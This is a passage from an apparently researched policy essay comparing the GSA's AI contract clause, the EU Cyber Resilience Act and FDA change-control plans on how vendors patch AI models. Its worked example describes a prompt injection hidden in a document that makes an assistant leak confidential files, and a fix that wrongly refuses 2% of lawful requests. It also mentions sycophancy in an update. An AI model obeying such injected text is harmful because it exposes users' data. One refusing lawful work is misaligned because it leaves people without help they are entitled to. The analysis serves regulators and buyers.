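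The coalition also warned that limits on the use of feedback could prevent contractors from fixing defects. Both drafts forbade contractors to use government data, which included prompts and answers, to improve AI models. If a vendor noticed a new jailbreak in an agency's traffic, it might not be allowed to use that example to retrain the filter that protects its other customers. It could write its own version of the attack if its staff were allowed to see enough to understand it, but the drafts also restricted human review of government data. These limits protect confidential information, but they could slow the repairs that make the vendor's update channel valuable.

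The June draft had already answered some complaints about the March one. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would no longer have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Before ending a contract because a model was biased, the government would first give the contractor a written warning and a chance to fix the problem. Both drafts would have made the contractor pay for removing the system in that case, but the June draft capped the amount at a percentage that the contracting officer would fill in.

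### The final clause

GSA issued a final clause in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing regulations before formally changing them. The clause took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier and could also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the text may change again.

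The final clause kept the seven-day notice but limited it to a "material change" that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or degrades the answers. It also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June version allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. An agency can therefore quickly protect itself from a bad update, but suspension stops the work that depends on the model and does not restore the previous version.

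GSA accepted several of the contractors' arguments. Under both drafts, a model "must be truthful", which the coalition considered impossible because every current model makes factual errors. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" from contractors instead. It also caps the cost of removing a rejected system at 25% of the affected order. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the 72-hour reporting requirement applies only to material violations of the clause, whereas the June draft covered any known violation.

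Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause largely follows this principle for subcontractors, passing duties down only to those that handle government data. It also exempts models from the passed-down foreign-control rules if their developers publish the code and training data, but not if they publish only the weights.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. A customer who is given only a retirement date cannot know whether the replacement will work. But as Zava acknowledges, private buyers lack GSA's bargaining power. A small company that buys through a standard online agreement is unlikely to get a trial period unless the vendor offers one to every customer.

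### The EU's duty to repair

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, treats security updates as part of what the manufacturer sells. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. The duty to report certain security problems has applied since September 11, 2026, and most of the other duties will apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that breaches the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

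The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally free of charge. Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default, but users must have a clear and easy way to opt out and be able to postpone an update temporarily. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, exclude products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates. These include products for professional networks, especially in factories and critical services where an update could disrupt operations. This exclusion is sensible given the disruption caused by the CrowdStrike outage.

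The manufacturer must also deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. This should make it easier for customers to accept a repair without the new features, and it addresses Massacci's complaint that vendors bundled the two. For AI, separating them works well when a vendor can fix a flaw by changing a filter, but less well when the vendor has to retrain the model.

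Manufacturers must generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for as long as they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers when this support period ends. Vendors retire most hosted AI models much sooner, but the Act would not necessarily require them to maintain each one for five years. A software manufacturer may fix only its latest version if users of older ones can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. A company that has to rewrite its prompts and repeat thousands of tests before moving to a new model could argue that it faces such costs, though the Act does not address this case.

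### How far the Act reaches hosted AI

Hosted AI falls under the Cyber Resilience Act only when it forms part of a product. The Act covers "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The effect depends on how the customer gets the model:

- If a company sells a phone app that sends questions to the company's own model, the Act probably covers both the app and the servers that answer.
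- If the app uses another developer's model through an API, the Act covers the app but probably not the other developer's servers. The app's manufacturer must still take care that outside components do not make its product insecure.
- If people use a chatbot only through a website, the Act probably does not cover it. Separate EU rules cover the security of cloud services.
- If a vendor delivers a model with the software that runs it, the Act probably covers the whole package. A file of weights by itself is a harder case, because the Act defines software as computer code.

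The Act also covers only some safeguard flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition fits a flaw that lets a hidden instruction make an AI assistant leak confidential files. It fits less well when someone persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, because the person is not attacking a computer system. The Act's right to opt out is awkward for safeguards that protect other people from the user, because the user could refuse updates to them.

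### The FDA's advance approval

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is difficult for AI devices, which may benefit from frequent retraining. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

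The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The maker describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The modifications must be specific enough to test, so a plan to "improve the model as needed" would not qualify. The device must also keep its intended use.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. The new version would have to find at least 94% of strokes and correctly clear at least 90% of healthy patients on a test set that the company had not used for training. These figures are invented. If a version found 96% of strokes but cleared only 88% of healthy patients, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use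 the plan to add tumour detection.

A plan like this addresses the risk that an update improves a model on average but makes it worse at something important. The regulator and the maker agree on limits before the maker has spent money on a particular update and wants to release it. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy in April 2025.

However, a plan covers only changes the maker anticipated, and new scanners are easier to anticipate than a new type of jailbreak. For an unforeseen change, the maker must determine whether a new application is required. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, probably does not require one. A repair that also makes a model refuse lawful requests is harder to fit into that exception.

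### One flaw under all three sets of rules

Suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant that reads documents. On day 0 the vendor discovers that an attacker can hide a sentence in a document that makes the assistant ignore its safeguards and reveal text from other confidential files. On day 1 the vendor has a new filter that stops the attack but also blocks 2% of lawful requests. A US agency uses the assistant under a GSA contract, a European company's customers use it in an app, and an American company uses it in a medical device that suggests drug doses from patients' records.

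| | GSA clause | Cyber Resilience Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the filter may ship | Day 1, as an emergency change under the June draft | Day 1, since the manufacturer must act without delay | Day 1 only if the plan covers the change and the filter passes every test |
| Who must hear about it | The contracting officer, promptly under the June draft and by day 8 under all versions if the change makes answers materially worse | The app's users, and the authorities if attackers are using the flaw | Users, as the plan specifies, and the FDA within ten working days if the repair reduces a risk to health |
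| The extra refusals | Possibly a breach under the March draft, but not under the later versions merely because they follow vendor policy | No specific limit | Allowed only within the limit set by the plan |

Under the March draft, the agency's vendor could have installed the filter on day 1, because the trial period applied only to new models. The agency might have argued that the extra refusals broke the ban. The vendor could have replied that it was stopping an attack rather than applying a discretionary policy, but it was unclear from the draft which argument would win. If the vendor had instead fixed the flaw with new weights, it would have had to make a reasonable effort to keep the old model, with its known flaw, available to the agency for 15 or 30 days.

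The June draft handled this better by allowing an emergency repair with prompt notice. The vendor would have had to tell the agency about the refusals and say whether the change was reversible. Under the final clause, the agency can also suspend the assistant if it cannot tolerate the refusals.

In all three versions, the seven-day rule covers harmful changes but not newly discovered flaws. If the vendor learns on day 0 of a flaw that was there from the start and that nobody has exploited, the rule does not require it to warn the agency. Both drafts did require a report within 72 hours of a security incident, so if the vendor learned on day 0 that someone had stolen files, it would have had to report the theft by day 3.

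Once the main duties apply in December 2027, the app's European manufacturer will have to repair the flaw without delay and tell users about it. If the filter runs on the manufacturer's servers, every user will get the repair at once. If it runs on users' devices, the repair will normally install automatically unless they have opted out or postponed it.

The reporting duty already applies. If the manufacturer has reliable evidence on day 0 that attackers are using the flaw, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after the repair becomes available, which is day 15 here. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. It does not need anyone's approval for a 2% refusal rate, although customers may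 complain or leave.

Suppose the medical device maker's plan allows it to retrain filters against new attacks, as long as the device refuses no more than 1% of lawful requests. The new filter fails this test. The maker could switch off document uploads while it develops a narrower filter, or apply to the FDA for permission to release the new one. The FDA aims to decide some straightforward applications within 30 days. If the plan had allowed 3%, the maker could have released the filter on day 1 once it had passed the other tests.

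A refusal can harm a patient if a doctor needs a dose quickly and has no other way to check it, though the limit may still seem too strict when attackers could steal patients' records. The FDA's approach makes the device maker weigh these risks before an emergency, but 1% may turn out to be the wrong limit for an attack that nobody had imagined.

If the device maker uses a hosted model, the AI vendor may install the new filter for all its customers on day 1. That would change the maker's product before the maker could run the tests in its plan. To prevent this, the maker would need a contract that let it delay filter changes, or a delivered model whose filters it controlled. Pinning the model version would not stop the filter from changing.

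GSA could borrow the FDA's idea of setting limits in advance. An agency and a vendor could agree that any emergency filter may go live immediately, but the vendor must narrow it within, say, ten days if it makes the assistant refuse more than 1% of a fixed set of the agency's lawful requests. The government already has the right to run its own tests, so it could check the refusal rate itself. The agency would then not have to choose between accepting the refusals indefinitely and suspending the assistant.
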